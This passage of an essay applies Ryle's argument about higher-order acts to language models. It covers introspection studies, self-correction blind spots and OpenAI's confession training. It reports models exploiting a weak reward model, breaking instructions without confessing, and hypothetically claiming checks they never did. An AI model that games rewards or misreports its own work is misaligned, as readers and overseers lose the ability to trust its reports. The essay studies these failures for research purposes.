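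Other results are mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that open-weight models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after the controls. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that changed a model's inner states while keeping the visible text fixed, and concludes that the model processes information about its own state before it answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a little extra training enabled a model to detect planted patterns with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy, which suggests that ordinary training leaves much of the ability unused.

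Ryle's argument doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. If Singh and colleagues are right, some reports respond to earlier activity without being about it, so they may not be higher-order acts; otherwise, they are higher-order acts about that activity. Either way, writing the report is further activity, which the model can review only later.

### Reports that track nothing

A model can also be right about itself without checking its own state. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a language model because it learned to say so in training. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) discusses a less obvious case, in which a report matches an inner state without depending on it, much as two unconnected clocks may show the same time.

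A state can also have effects without appearing in any report. In the experiments in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a model had what the paper calls a pain state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the experimenters could still detect it where the model formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error. But when they simply asked about the state while it was present, none of their ways of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

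A model may write "I have double-checked the figures" without having done so. By Ryle's definition, this can still be a higher-order act, like the child's applause for a pretence that never took place. But the figures remain unchecked, and a reader who trusts the report is less likely to check them. A model that has only learned the phrase can therefore leave far more than its latest act unreviewed.

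*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes telling such cases apart by testing whether the report shares computational structure with the decision it describes, rather than by relying on the report's wording.

Another approach is to train agents with almost no exposure to human text, as Wu and Xiao (2026) did in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. Their small agents had to send each other signals to complete a task, and each one received an echo of what it had sent. The agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the signal they had meant to send. This is a simple version of disowning "bread", and they can't have copied it from people's remarks about themselves. But the researchers supplied the echo, so the agents had to learn only what to do with it.

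### Correcting one's own mistakes and other people's

Ryle thought that people judge themselves much as they judge others, though probably less strictly. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a large difference of this kind in language models. Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. Some mistakes were trivial, such as answering 1 + 1 with 3, while others came in the middle of long mathematical solutions.

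Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

1 − (success rate with its own mistake ÷ success rate with the user's mistake).

If a model recovers from 80 per cent of mistakes in the user's message and 20 per cent of those in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 open-source models was 64.5 per cent. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 per cent.

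The models could often correct the mistakes, since they did so when a user seemed to have made them. They failed mostly because they didn't start a review. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were not among the 14 models and had little or no blind spot. On one set of maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered from 91.6 per cent of its own mistakes and 88.9 per cent of the user's.

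Tsui blames the blind spot on the training examples. In five widely used collections, the typical example contained no word such as "wait" or "but" that might introduce a correction, while examples from reasoning models often contained dozens. Further training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced one model's blind spot by 76 per cent.

Tsui also got models to correct more of their own mistakes by shifting their internal activity towards what it was when the user had made the mistake. At the strongest setting, one model occasionally started a new reply before making the correction, as though someone else had written the text it was correcting.

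This agrees with Ryle in one respect, because the models seem to use the same knowledge for both kinds of correction. But a blind spot of 64.5 per cent is not near parity, and the results for reasoning models suggest that its size depends on training.

The experiment is also not quite a test of self-assessment, because Tsui inserted mistakes that the models hadn't made into their answers. A model got a new turn after a mistake in the user's message, but could stop after a mistake in its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the new turn from the effect of whose text contains the mistake. When Tsui presented models' real mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them.

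A model might still know itself better than others know it, if it can draw on something they can't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had seen the same records of that behaviour. In another, which had the result Ryle would have expected, models judged sentences for features such as grammar. Each model's judgements followed its own probabilities for the sentences no more closely than they followed other models' probabilities.

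### What reviews a confession

Developers can also make a model review its answer every time. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists what the answer was supposed to do, whether it did each thing, and any doubts.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after its first sentence, which had 11. In its confession, it wrote that the answer hadn't kept to the word counts.

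In training, a separate program called a reward model scored the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault never lowered the score for the main answer. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so, and keep the reward for the original misbehaviour.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. The proportion of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher, because the 4.4 per cent is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 8.8 per cent of that half.

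The confession comments on the answer, and in training the reward model scores the confession. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak reward model, which the model learned to exploit in its main answers. OpenAI checked the confessions with a stronger evaluator and found that they still became more accurate. The evaluator's verdicts are further acts, so something else would have to check them.

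Once people are using the model, the reward model no longer scores each confession. Someone could ask for a second confession about the first, but nothing would check the second. It might not help much anyway, because OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as not realising that the answer contained a mistake. A model that overlooks a mistake once may well overlook it again.

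### Copying and replaying a run

A person who looks back on an act has to rely on memory and whatever evidence the act left behind. An engineer can pause a model after any token, copy the text and the stored results, and let the copy and the original continue separately. The engineer can also replay a run with the same random choices, which should produce the same words unless small rounding differences change them.

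In William James's example, an angry man changes his anger by naming it. A model avoids this problem if an engineer pauses it, asks a copy what the original was about to write, and then lets the original continue unaffected. Ten copies could review the same moment in ten different ways, but each copy's report is a new act that has not itself been reviewed.

It isn't clear whether the copy is commenting on itself. If it writes "I was about to mention bread", "I" indicates the copy by Ryle's account of index words, but the copy and the original were one run until the pause. Ryle's argument doesn't depend on settling this question, because it applies equally to book reviewers who comment on one another.

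Replaying a run also allows experiments that nobody could carry out on a person. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that an experimenter can't set a particular inner state in a human participant and then ask about it, but can only present a stimulus that may produce it. With a model, Lindsey could run the same conversation with and without a planted pattern and compare the reports. A model reporting its own state can't make this comparison, because it has only the state it is in.

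A replay is still a different event from the original run. If a hardware fault changed one number in the original, the replay probably won't repeat the fault, so a good replay can't prove that the original went well. Some acts are also unwise to replay, because a replay of a run that sent an email may send a second one.

### When a review comes too late

The gap Ryle described is usually harmless when a model is only writing a draft, because the model can correct mistakes before anyone uses the text. When an answer appears word by word, the model can't take back a token, but it can add "Wait, that's wrong", and most readers will have lost only a few seconds. The model may not have checked its last correction, but a reader can ask it to look again.

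The timing of a review matters more when the model sends something. Suppose a model writes 1,000 emails, 50 of which contain a serious mistake, and its review finds 40 of them. If it reviews and corrects the emails before sending them, 10 bad emails go out, but if it reviews them afterwards, all 50 go out and it can only apologize for the 40 it found.

Ten of the 50 bad emails go out because the review misses them, and the other 40 go out only because the review comes too late. Neither number follows from Ryle's argument, and developers can stop those 40 by having the model review emails before it sends them. But it may be optimistic to assume that the review finds 40 mistakes out of 50. When Tsui tested models on their own mistakes, finding a tenth of them was near the top of the range. At that rate, 45 bad emails would go out even if the review came first.

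Reviewing emails before they are sent can also cause harm. Suppose a reviewer wrongly holds back an email telling a hospital that a blood delivery will be late. Nobody has yet reviewed the decision to hold it, and by the time someone does, the warning may be useless.

The repaired version of Ryle's argument does limit models in one way, because a model can't check the outcome of an act before performing it. Before sending an email, it can check the address and the text, but not whether the email reached the right person. If the act is irreversible, the model can check the outcome only when it's too late to undo it.

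Rehearsal can make this less dangerous. Before deleting old files, a program can delete them from a copy of the disk and check whether anything important is missing. But the rehearsal and the real deletion are separate acts. If someone saves a new file in the old folder between them, the real deletion will destroy that file even though the rehearsal went perfectly.

OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. If a model deletes a folder and then confesses that it was the wrong one, the owner knows what to restore from the backup. Without a backup, the confession can only help the owner prevent the next mistake.
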